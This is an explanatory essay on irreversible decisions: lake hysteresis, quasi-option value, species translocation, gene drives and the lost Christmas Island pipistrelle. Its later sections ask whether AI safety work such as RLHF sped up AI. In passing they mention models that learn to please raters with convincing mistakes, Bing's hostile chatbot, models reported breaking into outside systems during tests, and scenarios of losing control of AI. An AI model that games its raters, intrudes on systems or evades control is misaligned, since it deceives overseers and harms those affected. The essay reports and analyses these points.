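Some systems stay changed even after the pressure on them returns to its old level. This is called hysteresis, and shallow lakes are a standard example. Phosphorus from farms and sewage feeds algae, which turn clear water green. In 1999 Stephen Carpenter, Donald Ludwig and William Brock studied the problem with a model that, in simplified units, looks like this:

d*X*/d*t* = *a* − *bX* + *X*²/(1 + *X*²)

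*X* is the phosphorus in the water, *a* is the inflow, and *b* is the rate at which phosphorus sinks or flows out. The last term is the phosphorus the lake bed releases back into the water. This release rises steeply once the water holds a moderate amount of phosphorus.

Suppose *b* is 0.55 and the inflow rises slowly from zero. The lake stays clear until the inflow reaches about 0.083, when a surge of phosphorus from the lake bed turns the water green. Managers then cut the inflow to 0.06. Before the lake turned green, it held 0.15 units of phosphorus at that inflow, but now it settles at 1.12. It clears only if they cut the inflow below about 0.047. If *b* is less than 0.5, a lake that has turned green stays green even with no inflow at all.

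A plan to stop at the first sign of trouble can fail in such a system, because stopping may no longer be enough by the time anyone sees the trouble. The rabbits on Macquarie may have been a similar case. If cats can control a small rabbit population but not a large one, putting the cats back in 2006 would not have ended the boom.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Two papers from 1974, one by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by Claude Henry, examined irreversible choices, such as whether to develop a wild area. A planner who leaves the area wild can still develop it later, but a developed area may never become wild again. A planner who compares only the average benefits, as if no one will learn anything more, will therefore develop too readily, even if that planner doesn't mind risk.

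Arrow and Fisher called the missing benefit quasi-option value. A common way to define it is:

quasi-option value = value of waiting if one will learn before choosing − value of waiting if one will not

For the earlier example of an action that gains 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses 12, waiting is worth 6 if we learn which outcome would occur before deciding, and 1.2 if we learn nothing. The quasi-option value is the difference, 4.8, which equals the value of perfect information in the previous section.

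The table compares four choices.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now, with no way to undo it | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 | 1.2 |
| Wait, learn the sign, and act only if it is positive | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6.0 |
| Act now, and undo a bad result at a total loss of 3 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 3 | 4.8 |
| Wait, with a 20% chance of losing 20 and the opportunity | 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 20 | 0.8 |

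Being able to undo a bad result makes acting now four times as valuable, and nearly as good as waiting when delay causes no loss. Even an unreliable remedy helps, since acting now is still worth 3.0 if the remedy works only half the time and the full 12 is lost when it fails.

Reversibility can also change the decision. The adviser who puts the probability of success at 0.5 expects an irreversible action to lose 1.0 on average and a fully reversible one to gain 3.5. This adviser should act if the chance of undoing the damage is more than about 22%. Someone who overestimates that chance will approve actions that do harm on average.

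### When waiting loses

In the last row of the table, waiting is worse than acting irreversibly before the sign is known. The figures in that row are changes from today's situation and assume that acting now would remove the danger. Doing nothing no longer scores zero, because the danger exists whether or not anyone is studying the problem.

Waiting is worth 6 − 26*q*, where *q* is the chance of losing both the 20 and the opportunity. It beats the irreversible action if *q* is below about 18%, but beats the reversible one only if *q* is below about 5%. So a manager who has a good way to undo mistakes should tolerate much less delay than one who does not.

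Quasi-option value gives little or no reason to wait in several other situations:

- No one will learn anything that could change the decision before it has to be made. Waiting with learning is then worth no more than waiting without it.
- The information comes only from acting. Economists including Jon Miller and Frank Lad pointed out in the 1980s that this can reverse the usual advice and favour doing some of the action now. The cat trial on one island is an example.
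- The benefits arrive later and count for less. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the 6 from waiting falls below 4.8 after about four and a half years, though it takes 33 years to fall to 1.2.
- Delay is itself irreversible, as when a species may die out.

### Rules for moving species

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments, charities and Indigenous peoples' organisations, has written reversibility into its advice on moving animals and plants. Its *Guidelines for Reintroductions and Other Conservation Translocations* (2013) cover everything from reinforcing an existing population to introducing a species where it has never lived.

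IUCN wants every release plan to include an exit strategy. Before the release, managers should decide which signs would indicate failure, how long they will tolerate them, and which side effects would be unacceptable. They should also find out whether removing the animals would be acceptable, and keep in mind that they may need money to end the project or repair damage.

An exit plan may still fail when it matters most. IUCN warns that species released outside their native range can do extreme harm that is hard to foresee and may appear only long afterwards. By then, the animals may be too widespread to remove, and ending the releases would do little more than save money.

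IUCN sets a stricter rule for releases outside the native range, which should not go ahead if much uncertainty remains or no one can reliably show that the risk is low. The summary of the guidelines applies a similar rule to any translocation whose risks remain uncertain. Taken literally, that would stop almost all translocations, so the narrower rule is more workable.

IUCN also recognises that the risks of acting and of waiting change over time. While a population is large, the main risk of moving some of its members is to the destination. As the population shrinks, losing those members becomes riskier for it, while the risk to the destination stays the same.

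Rout, McDonald-Madden and colleagues (2013), in *How to Decide Whether to Move Species Threatened by Climate Change*, offer a way to calculate whether a release is worthwhile. If all that matters about the species is whether it survives somewhere, their decision tree gives a net benefit of:

*B* = *W*[*P*₁ + *S*(1 − *P*₁) − *P*₀] + *SHE*

*P*₀ is the chance that the original population survives if managers leave it alone, and *P*₁ is the chance if they take animals from it. *S* is the chance that the new population establishes itself, and *H* is the chance that it then harms its new home. *W* is the value of the species' survival, and *E* is the harm, a negative number on the same scale. The part in square brackets is the increase in the species' chance of survival.

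One example is the tuatara, a New Zealand reptile whose eggs produce more males in warmer nests. On North Brother Island, a population of 550 could be hatching only males by 2085 if the climate warms by 3–4°C. In a population model, it has a 43% chance of surviving for 150 years. Moving 50 animals to a cooler site would lower that to 42%, but the new population would have a 90% chance of success and, once established, a 10% chance of causing harm.

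With these figures, the move raises the chance that at least one population survives from 43% to 94%. If we treat the North Brother tuatara as the whole species, the move is worthwhile unless the possible harm is more than about 5.7 times as bad as losing them. The site is hypothetical, and Rout and colleagues based the last two probabilities on earlier tuatara releases.

The decision tree has no branch in which managers discover harm and remove the animals. A large reptile in a sanctuary and an insect that can fly across a continent would get the same score if their other inputs matched, though the reptile would be far easier to recapture. Users can add branches, and a removal branch seems worth adding. It would have to count the loss of the new population as well as the harm avoided.

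### Limits on gene drives

An exit is especially hard to plan for a gene drive, a genetic change built to spread through a wild population. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to half its offspring. A common type of drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all the offspring inherit it, and it can spread even if it harms its carriers.

In the simplest model, the gene drive works perfectly, doesn't reduce its carriers' fitness, and the animals mate at random. The share of unaltered gene copies is then squared in each generation. If 1% of copies carry the drive at the start, 47% do after six generations and more than 99% do after nine. Nine generations of mosquitoes can pass within a year, which is too fast for the monitoring that conservation managers usually do.

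One safeguard is to test in stages. The World Health Organization's guidance on genetically modified mosquitoes recommends moving from the laboratory to confined trials, then to staged open releases, and finally to long-term surveillance. Staging works well for a change that stays where people put it. But a small release of a self-sustaining gene drive may spread, so deciding to move from cage trials to an open release can be close to deciding to deploy it fully.

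Researchers have therefore designed drives with built-in limits or ways to reverse them.

| Design | How it works | What it may leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Daisy chain | Each part drives the next, but nothing drives the first. As the first part dies out, the others lose their drive in turn. | The altered gene, until natural selection or chance removes it |
| Threshold drive | It spreads only when carriers make up more than a certain share of the population. | Little or nothing, if managers release enough unaltered animals |
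| Reversal drive | A second drive overwrites the first. | Engineered DNA from the second drive |

Charleston Noble, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues showed in models in 2019 that a daisy-chain drive stops by itself. A threshold drive is designed to have hysteresis, so the population can stay either altered or unaltered until someone pushes it past the threshold. If that threshold is 50% and all 10,000 animals on an island carry the drive, managers must release more than 10,000 unaltered animals to remove it. A reversal drive may not eliminate the drive it targets, since Michael Vella and colleagues found in a 2017 model that both could remain in the population, sometimes in repeating cycles.

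These limits make a drive less powerful. A daisy chain or threshold drive usually needs larger or repeated releases, which may be practical on an island but very costly across a continent. None of the three designs can restore a species that has died out.

### The votes in Abu Dhabi

IUCN's members debated reversibility at their October 2025 congress in Abu Dhabi, where they considered two motions on synthetic biology, the use of genetic tools to redesign living things. One motion proposed a policy for judging each use separately, and the other proposed a moratorium on releasing engineered wild species.

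IUCN's draft *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025) asked members not to consider releasing modified wild organisms that could reproduce and spread in nature, including those with gene drives, until a later congress voted otherwise. Contained research would continue. The sponsors gave irreversibility as one of their main reasons. More than 90 organisations backed a moratorium, according to Save Our Seeds' *No “Undo Button” for Nature* (2025).

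The members approved the policy on 14 October (IUCN, *6th Sitting vote results*, 2025). The majority was 88%, according to *Innovation Wins* (2025) by Revive & Restore, which funds such research and campaigned against the moratorium. The next day the members accepted five amendments to the moratorium but then rejected the moratorium itself (IUCN, *8th Sitting vote results*, 2025). IISD's *IUCN Congress Bulletin* (2025), an independent account of the meeting, describes the defeat as narrow. Beyond GM's *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025), written by opponents of the technology, puts the margin at one vote.

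IUCN (2025) says its policy neither supports nor opposes synthetic biology but sets up a process for deciding case by case. In the same resolution, it called for additional precautionary safeguards on releasing genetically modified wild organisms, though neither the policy nor the resolution binds governments.

The moratorium fitted Arrow and Fisher's argument well in some ways. It would have postponed the irreversible step while allowing research to continue, and the members could have lifted it later. But the congress normally meets every four years, which is a long wait for a species in rapid decline. Laboratory work also can't fully show how an altered animal will behave in the wild.

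The moratorium might also have reduced the learning that was supposed to justify it. Ryan Phelan, a co-founder of Revive & Restore, argued that a moratorium would make it harder for scientists to get money and permission from their own institutions, though she has an interest in the outcome (Michigan Public, *Scientists are modifying wildlife DNA. Should these species be released into nature?*, 2025).

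Guy Reeves, a scientist who works with a German group that backed the moratorium, told the same reporter that he keeps encountering the idea that people will be clever enough to fix any problems they create. The earlier calculation supports his concern, because overconfidence in a remedy can make a harmful action look worthwhile.

The motion covered organisms that differ in how easily people could remove them. A blight-resistant chestnut takes years to produce seed, and foresters can fell the trees in a trial plot. A mosquito with a self-sustaining gene drive offers neither the delay nor a comparable way to remove it. The new policy can treat these cases differently only if the people applying it ask about removal and restoration as well as expected benefits.

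### The pipistrelle

The Christmas Island pipistrelle was a 3.5-gram bat that lived only on Christmas Island, an Australian territory. It was still common in 1984. *Acting fast helps avoid extinction* (Martin, Nally and colleagues, 2012) traces what scientists knew about its decline and what the government did.

| Date | Evidence or advice | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 and 1998 | Surveys showed a marked decline. | The government listed the bat as endangered in 2001. |
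| 2004 | A recovery plan recommended more monitoring and research into the cause. | Intensive monitoring began. |
| 2006 | Numbers had fallen by more than 80% since 1994. Scientists called for a captive population. | The government changed the listing to critically endangered. |
| January 2009 | As few as 20 bats remained. Experts said they knew enough to breed them and warned of extinction by June. | The minister recommended a trial with a similar species and then set up a working group. |
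| 28 June 2009 | The working group advised capturing the bats as soon as possible. | The government agreed on 1 July. |
| August 2009 | Searchers found one bat and could not catch it. | In September, the minister announced that the rescue had failed. |

The last recording of the bat dates from 26 August 2009. Martin and colleagues write that the species was "monitored to extinction".

In 2006, the government had four options. It could start captive breeding, keep studying and managing the suspected threats, openly give up on the bat and spend the money on species with better prospects, or put off the decision. It put off the decision, which lost the chance to save the bat and freed less money for other species than giving up would have.

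More research had little value by then. Scientists never established the cause of the decline, which probably involved several invasive species and perhaps a disease. They needed to know the cause to make the island safe, but they could have caged some bats without knowing it. There was also little need for the trial with a related species, because people had known how to keep such bats for more than 40 years. Catching the bats might have killed a few, but it would have kept more choices open than leaving them on the island, because managers could have released the survivors later.

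Martin and colleagues concede that the bat might have died out anyway. They contrast it with the orange-bellied parrot, another Australian species whose decline scientists had followed for years. In March 2010, an analysis suggested the parrot would disappear from the wild within three to five years. Its recovery team began urgent work within a day and drafted a plan within three weeks. The team took 21 more young birds into captivity during the next breeding season.

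Martin and colleagues, some of whom had worked on these species, attribute much of the difference between the two cases to leadership. The parrot had a long-standing team with recognised authority, while the people who knew most about the bat could only advise. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. The parrot team already had about 170 birds in captivity and needed only to strengthen an existing programme. Martin and colleagues also note that the parrot was relatively charismatic, while the bat was small and lived on an island. They say that only a systematic analysis of many cases could separate the effects of leadership, governance and charisma.

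Their most useful recommendation is that a recovery plan should state which monitoring results will trigger which actions. The parrot's plan specified actions in response to monitoring and research, but the bat's did not. A trigger sets when waiting must end, just as a stopping rule sets when an action must end. If the bat's plan had required capture once numbers fell by half, for instance, the decision would have come years earlier, when there were many more bats to catch.

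### Precaution and intended consequences

Both sides of the synthetic biology debate say they want to prevent irreversible loss. The moratorium's sponsors invoked the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, a statement of environmental principles that governments adopted at a UN conference. Under the principle's best-known version, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not postpone cost-effective preventive measures because they lack full scientific certainty.

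In those terms, the principle is as much a warning against delay as against action. It would have supported capturing the pipistrelles in 2006, when their decline was clear but its cause was unclear. Stronger versions forbid an action until its supporters show that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that such a rule, applied consistently, forbids every option, because inaction has risks too. His objection is especially strong when the sign of an action's effect is uncertain, since no one knows which option is cautious.

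The Intended Consequences statement starts from the harm done by inaction. It came out of a Revive & Restore effort, launched in 2021, to shift attention from feared side effects to the results that conservationists want. Two of the statement's advocates, including Revive & Restore's co-founder, argue in Scientific American's *To Restore Biodiversity, Embrace Biotech’s ‘Intended Consequences’* that people who endlessly worry about unintended effects will end up watching a mass extinction. They still want a thorough risk assessment before any release, so their dispute with the moratorium's supporters is mainly about who should bear the burden of proof and how long to wait.

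The pipistrelle supports the advocates' claim that hesitation can destroy a species, but rescuing the bat required people to catch it, not to use a new technology with unknown effects on an ecosystem. The advocates' main example was the American chestnut. A fungus had killed some four billion of the trees by the 1940s, and scientists had added a wheat gene that helps the tree resist it. Early tests were reassuring, including one in which tadpoles ate the fallen leaves without harm, and the advocates called the modified tree a critical proof of concept while federal regulators were still reviewing it.

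In December 2023, the American Chestnut Foundation withdrew its support for that line of trees. Researchers had discovered that, because of a mix-up years earlier, they had been working with the wrong line, and the foundation reported poor growth and uneven resistance to the fungus. An early large-scale planting would have spread the wrong tree. Delay also did less harm than it had for the bat. Wild chestnuts still sprout from old roots and breeders keep living trees, so the chance to restore the species did not depend on acting that year.

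## Has AI safety research sped up the AI it was meant to make safe?

A research method is even harder to take back than a released insect, because anyone who has read about it can use it. The most fully argued case of possible backfire in AI strategy concerns a method that safety researchers developed to make AI systems do what people want. OpenAI used it to turn a language model, a program that predicts text, into ChatGPT, whose success drew billions of dollars into making AI more capable.

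### Advancing safety faster than capabilities

Many people in AI safety doubted that anyone could stop AI progress. They hoped instead to speed up alignment research more than they sped up capabilities research. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Under this plan, success depends on how much people know about alignment when dangerous AI arrives.

Suppose the field gains *r* units of useful knowledge a year. A project that adds *s* units but brings dangerous AI closer by *t* years has a net effect of

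*s* − *rt*

Suppose the AI safety field makes 8 units of progress a year. A project that adds 6 units but brings dangerous AI six months closer has a net effect of +2, because the field loses 4 units of progress. The net effect is zero if the project brings dangerous AI nine months closer, and −2 if it brings it a year closer.

A single research project can easily make AI safer and also speed up its development, because many of the faults that make an AI system unsafe also make it hard to sell. A company gains little from a model that ignores instructions or invents answers. Fixing those faults also gives investors a reason to fund the next model.

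### Learning from people's ratings

Nobody can write a formula for a helpful and honest answer, but most people can tell which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on those preferences. A typical version has four steps:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the language model learns to imitate them. This step is called supervised fine-tuning.
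2. The model writes several answers to each new request, and people rank them.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts the rankings.
4. Engineers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

The reward model usually treats the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

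1/(1 + e^−(*R*ᴀ − *R*ʙ))

where *R*ᴀ and *R*ʙ are the two scores. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%.

RLHF rewards whatever pleases the raters, including convincing mistakes. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Paul Christiano wrote that he had expected this problem when he worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He wanted a simple version working first, so that researchers could study how it failed and move on to harder methods. One of these is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge answers that the person could not check alone. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* cites his description of RLHF as a "basic solution" that would make work on harder methods easier.

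### From safety research to ChatGPT

Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015. In 2017, he and his colleagues published a working version that trained simulated agents to do simple tasks. OpenAI's safety team applied it to language models in 2019 and then improved it until it seemed ready for commercial use. Another team at the company used it to make InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, which OpenAI released in January 2022.

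Richard Ngo's history *What just happened?* (2026) describes a second way safety research may have sped up AI. Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, recalls John Schulman, a co-founder, presenting WebGPT as alignment research, on the grounds that a model that can look things up online will be more honest. Several researchers who cared about safety joined the project. One researcher on the team called ChatGPT "WebGPT minus the Web". As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT took much of its code from WebGPT and its techniques from InstructGPT.

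OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and analysts at UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. Safety researchers helped to build it, but they disagree about how much later something like it would have appeared without their help.

### Days, weeks or months?

Christiano thinks the effect on timing was tiny. Safety researchers were a small share of the people working on AI and weren't trying to speed it up, and he expected others to adopt RLHF once it mattered commercially. He guesses that his own work in those years sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent and brought powerful AI closer by a few days (0.3% of four years is about four days).

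*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* supports his point about numbers with a rough count of 300 full-time technical safety researchers, compared with at least 100,000 people in machine learning. But a few people can have a disproportionately large effect. Christiano guesses that he was among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, though not among the top ten.

Christiano published his defence on LessWrong. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, replied that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He said he had been warning researchers for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI. He estimated that ChatGPT led to roughly $10 billion in extra investment. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was easy to use and the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He expected people to notice soon anyway, probably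 when OpenAI released GPT-4.

Habryka and Christiano turned out to disagree less than it had seemed once they compared figures. Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was only 2–5% of it. Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI closer by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go to projects aimed directly at very powerful AI. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which would be at least 4 to 8 weeks.

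At four to eight weeks, *s* − *rt* is positive if RLHF taught safety researchers more than the whole field would otherwise learn in a month or two. That seems likely, since so much later alignment work builds on RLHF. But counting weeks leaves out another of Habryka's main worries, that ChatGPT would bring in more competitors. He thought that Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the existing laboratories, and that regulation would be harder with both racing.

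If others would soon have developed RLHF anyway, the early work also did less good, because its only benefit was a head start. Christiano says this was valuable because it let researchers begin sooner on methods such as debate. Ngo replies that those methods mostly never came, and that Anthropic instead handed more and more of the checking to AI systems.

### What the raters preferred

The size of the effect depends partly on how good a chatbot OpenAI could have made without RLHF. Christiano thinks supervised training on good conversations would have worked about as well. Ngo counters with a result that OpenAI published with InstructGPT. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and models with more of them are usually more capable and cost more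 to run. By this measure, the new training improved the answers more than a hundredfold increase in size did.

Whether that contradicts Christiano depends on how the larger model was trained. Ngo assumes it had supervised fine-tuning. If so, the comparison isolates the effect of the ratings. OpenAI's announcement describes it only as a GPT-3 model. If it was ordinary GPT-3, the smaller model had learned from people's sample answers as well as their ratings, so the result doesn't show which made the difference.

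OpenAI had also trained InstructGPT to please its raters, so a test based on their approval favoured the model. Beth Barnes, who works on evaluating AI models, suggested that it had probably overfitted to their tastes. Ngo at first thought this changed little, but later conceded it could greatly reduce the hundredfold figure. He still finds it suspicious that Christiano, a co-author of the InstructGPT study, did not discuss this result in his defence.

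Habryka and Ngo also point to the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, which became notorious for hostile and erratic replies. Microsoft seems to have trained it without RLHF, though that was an outsider's inference. One critic of the comparison blamed careless training instead, because earlier models without RLHF had not shown some of the same faults. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, provides better evidence. He said "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot" after his company tried the method, which he had expected to fail because it seemed too easy.

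RLHF therefore probably mattered more commercially than Christiano said in 2023. But this evidence doesn't show when someone would have built a good chatbot without the safety researchers, or whether a rival would have invented RLHF a year later.

### The overhang argument

Christiano also argues that holding back progress can be dangerous, because the delayed progress may later arrive all at once. People in AI safety call the stored-up potential an overhang. In the invented figures below, hardware limits how capable AI can be, and that limit doubles every year. In one scenario, developers always use all the hardware they have. In the other, they hold back for four years and then catch up in one year.

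| Year | Ceiling set by hardware | Capability with steady progress | Capability if held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 32 |

Suppose AI becomes dangerous enough to study properly at level 8 and too powerful to control at level 32. With steady progress, researchers have two years between those levels. If developers hold back and then catch up at a constant rate, researchers have about five months. AI reaches level 32 in year 5 either way, so the early progress moves 1.6 years of research time from before level 8 to after it. That is a gain if a year of research on nearly dangerous systems is worth more than a year before they exist. Christiano thinks it is worth far more, because researchers could then observe the failures they now have to imagine.

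The argument holds only if the ceiling stays where it is, whatever developers do. Suppose instead that early success attracts so much money that the ceiling doubles every six months from year 2. AI then reaches level 8 after 2.5 years and level 32 after 3.5. Researchers get one year in the dangerous period, instead of the five months they would have had if developers had held back, but they have 18 months less overall. The early progress then helps only if a year in the dangerous period is worth more than 3.5 calm years.

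Ngo argues that the limits have not held. Safety advocates cited overhangs to defend speeding up algorithmic progress, investment and public awareness of AI, each time assuming that something else would limit later progress. Other advocates worked to get American visas for AI researchers. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", because the limit was always whatever no safety advocate had yet decided to work on.

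Investment is now raising the hardware limit, which had seemed the hardest to move. AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and five technology companies now spend more on capital projects than the world invests in oil and gas production. Ngo also remembers Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would reduce a hardware overhang. Ngo later learned that Altman was planning to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would raise the hardware limit further.

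Many of the people who accepted overhang arguments now take seriously the idea that AI could rapidly improve its own software without more hardware. If it can, a lack of hardware would not hold progress back when it matters most.

Several people defended the argument in replies to Ngo. One pointed out that its supporters had always expected early progress to bring powerful AI sooner, and had claimed only that the last stage would be slower. That stage would still be slower if AI improved its own software, because it would have fewer chips to do it with. Another person agreed but noted that such self-improvement now seems likely to arrive just as spending on hardware grows fastest, which would be close to the worst possible timing.

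The defenders' logic is right, and in the example the dangerous period stays longer even after the ceiling moves. But the advantage shrinks as AI's success leads people to build more hardware, and they have built far more. Even Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and disputes much else in Ngo's history, thinks the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked in retrospect.

### How safety concerns helped to found the laboratories

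Worry about AI also contributed to the founding of the three companies that lead the field. Shane Legg had given talks on the dangers of advanced AI before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. In 2015, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good if someone other than Google, which by then owned DeepMind, did it first. They and others founded OpenAI that year. In 2021, Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic, with safety as its stated purpose.

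According to Ngo, people at all three companies then used safety to argue for building larger models. Amodei led the work to scale up GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, and told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, did much to persuade DeepMind to take language models seriously and helped start its first large one in 2020. Anthropic's first paper described a general-purpose assistant as a laboratory for alignment. Ngo objects that no such assistant existed at the time, so Anthropic was creating the problem it proposed to solve.

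Defenders of these decisions say that AI would have advanced anyway. One reply to Ngo argues that Google Brain, Facebook's AI laboratory, Nvidia and the universities would all have continued their work. Progress would have been slower, but the heads of the leading companies might never have spoken publicly about the risk of extinction, leaving campaigners for a pause with less to quote. Another reply estimates the total acceleration at two to four years at most, because large models were bound to work for whoever first paid for enough computing power.

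Language models may also be safer than what they replaced. DeepMind had been trying to produce general intelligence by training agents in simulated worlds. One advantage Marks cites is that language models write out their reasoning in text that people can read and monitor. Ngo doubts that safety researchers chose language models for this reason. He notes that researchers who called reinforcement learning dangerous went on to pioneer reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

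His better reply is that safety researchers were deeply involved in all three competitors, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, each of which developed a system like ChatGPT in 2022. If any one group had held back, another would have released a chatbot before long, so each could reasonably claim that its own effect was small. But if all three had held back, the delay might have been much longer. Christiano's estimate of a few days is for one person, and adding up such estimates would not give the effect of the whole movement.

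### Measuring the overlap

If safety research and capabilities research often produce the same improvements, a test meant to measure safety may mostly measure capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) checked this for dozens of chat models on many safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. For each benchmark, it calculated how closely the scores followed the models' general capabilities and the amount of computing used to train them.

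Scores on many benchmarks correlated closely with capability, and a co-author of the study has since put the share at about half. These include tests of how well a model's answers match human preferences, which RLHF aims to improve. A company that had only trained a larger model could therefore report progress on such a benchmark, which the researchers called safetywashing. They recommended that people who propose a safety benchmark publish its correlation with capability. A low correlation does not make a benchmark good, since a test that measured nothing useful would also have one.

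The study is often relevant to arguments like Ngo's, but it does not show whether safety research speeds up AI. It shows only a correlation across models, in which more capable models tend to score better on these tests. It does undermine one defense of the plan, because rising scores on such a benchmark are not evidence that safety has improved relative to capability.

More recent reports have the same ambiguity. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), a personal overview, says models are becoming more aligned on several measures as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes. Either alignment methods work better on more capable models, or the measures partly test capability.

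Some researchers have nevertheless become much less worried. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Another researcher left his safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. If they are right, the benefits of practical alignment work could outweigh months of acceleration. But both reached this view before mid-2026, when companies disclosed that their AI models had broken into outside systems during tests.

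### Pessimization and the replies

Ngo calls the tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals "pessimization", and thinks much of the alignment community has it. He argues that people who set out to put safety ahead of capabilities did a great deal for capabilities, and explained it with arguments flexible enough to justify almost anything. He concludes that neither they nor a community that fails to hold them to account should be trusted with great power. He does not claim to know that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, which he says would take a kind of large-scale reasoning he can't do reliably.

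One critic objected that "pessimizing" a goal suggests a backfire, a result worse than doing nothing, which Ngo had not shown. The critic thought the field had improved alignment by this standard, since without it people would know less about how to align a model of any given ability. A more sympathetic reader agreed, but compared the field with what it could have done by refusing capabilities work and staying out of the leading companies. By that comparison, the field may have done badly, though this would be a failure rather than a backfire.

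Marks accepts that alignment research made AI more valuable and so sped up its development. He says he would have made the same choices in Christiano's position, so if those choices did harm, he would have reason to change his own work. But he thinks Ngo treats the benefits as close to zero without showing that they are. Today's models could do far more damage than they do, and Marks believes they mostly refrain because of how people trained them. Ngo grants that many things have gone better than he expected but attributes most of them to luck.

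Ngo conceded more on whether anyone could have foreseen the harm. A reader pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders and a severe critic of most alignment research, had praised a follow-up study in which OpenAI used RLHF to train models to summarise text. Yudkowsky liked that the researchers had measured how the method broke down when they pushed it too far. Ngo said this moved him somewhat towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight.

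### One history and no comparison group

Estimates of how much safety research sped up AI range from a few days to four years. All are judgements, because no one can observe what would have happened if safety researchers had stayed away from language models. Most of the people making these judgements worked at the companies concerned or have argued about them for years.

The record also leaves out much of what researchers chose not to do. Jan Kulveit, who works with a research group in Prague, recalls that in early 2023 the group saw several easy ways to make language models more capable, including giving them space to write out their thinking, but published none of them. Kulveit says the group got almost no credit for this and struggled for a time to keep staff and raise money. A history based on published papers and products therefore tends to make the field look more reckless than it was.

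One case comes close to testing whether withholding research slows AI. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, makes language models better at hard problems. Ngo reports that an independent researcher known as Janus knew of it more than a year before it became common and did not publicise it, apparently to avoid speeding up AI. Someone who persuaded another group to keep quiet about it is no longer sure that this made any difference. The technique spread anyway, which supports the view that others will soon find whatever safety researchers withhold. But it was a simple technique that anyone with access to a model could discover, whereas RLHF took a well-funded team several years to develop.

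Marks says he would reconsider his career if a careful accounting showed that practical alignment work had done more harm than good. Ngo thinks nobody can do that accounting reliably, and would rather judge whether people reasoned honestly. He wants researchers to state publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and to admit when those beliefs prove wrong. That would make self-deception easier to catch, but it would not show whether their work did more good than harm, because the outcome doesn't depend only on how well they reasoned.

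## Which other AI safety actions could do more harm than good?

People arguing about RLHF can draw on about ten years of history. Most of the other AI safety actions that people disagree on, as to whether they help or harm, are newer, and some are only proposals. Of the six cases below, researchers have run a controlled experiment on only one, the effect of writing about dangerous AI. The evidence for the others consists of simulations, polls, incident reports and the judgement of people who often have a stake in the answer.

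### Should few companies build AI, or many?

People who fear that humans will lose control of AI often want only a few companies to build it. In November 2025, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a Washington research centre on technology and security, explained why to the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. Two leading companies can agree on precautions more easily than ten can, and a regulator has fewer firms to watch. But if the companies avoid disaster, a very small group of people will hold an extremely powerful technology. Toner thinks that has historically gone badly for everyone else.

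People could abuse that power without staging a coup. In one scenario from an 80,000 Hours interview with Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, Americans keep voting and grow richer while a few people decide foreign policy, steer investment and shape what the public hears.

The better policy depends on how likely people are to lose control of AI. Toner's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said that similarly well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control between 0.1% and 50%, and that discussion has not brought their estimates closer. If concentrating development cut this chance by a third but added 5 percentage points to the chance that someone abuses the power, and both outcomes were equally bad, concentration would be the better policy only if the initial chance of losing control were above 15%.

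| Chance of losing control if many companies build AI | Reduction from concentrating | Added chance of abused power | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03 points | 5 points | −5.0 points |
| 5% | 1.7 points | 5 points | −3.3 points |
| 15% | 5 points | 5 points | 0 |
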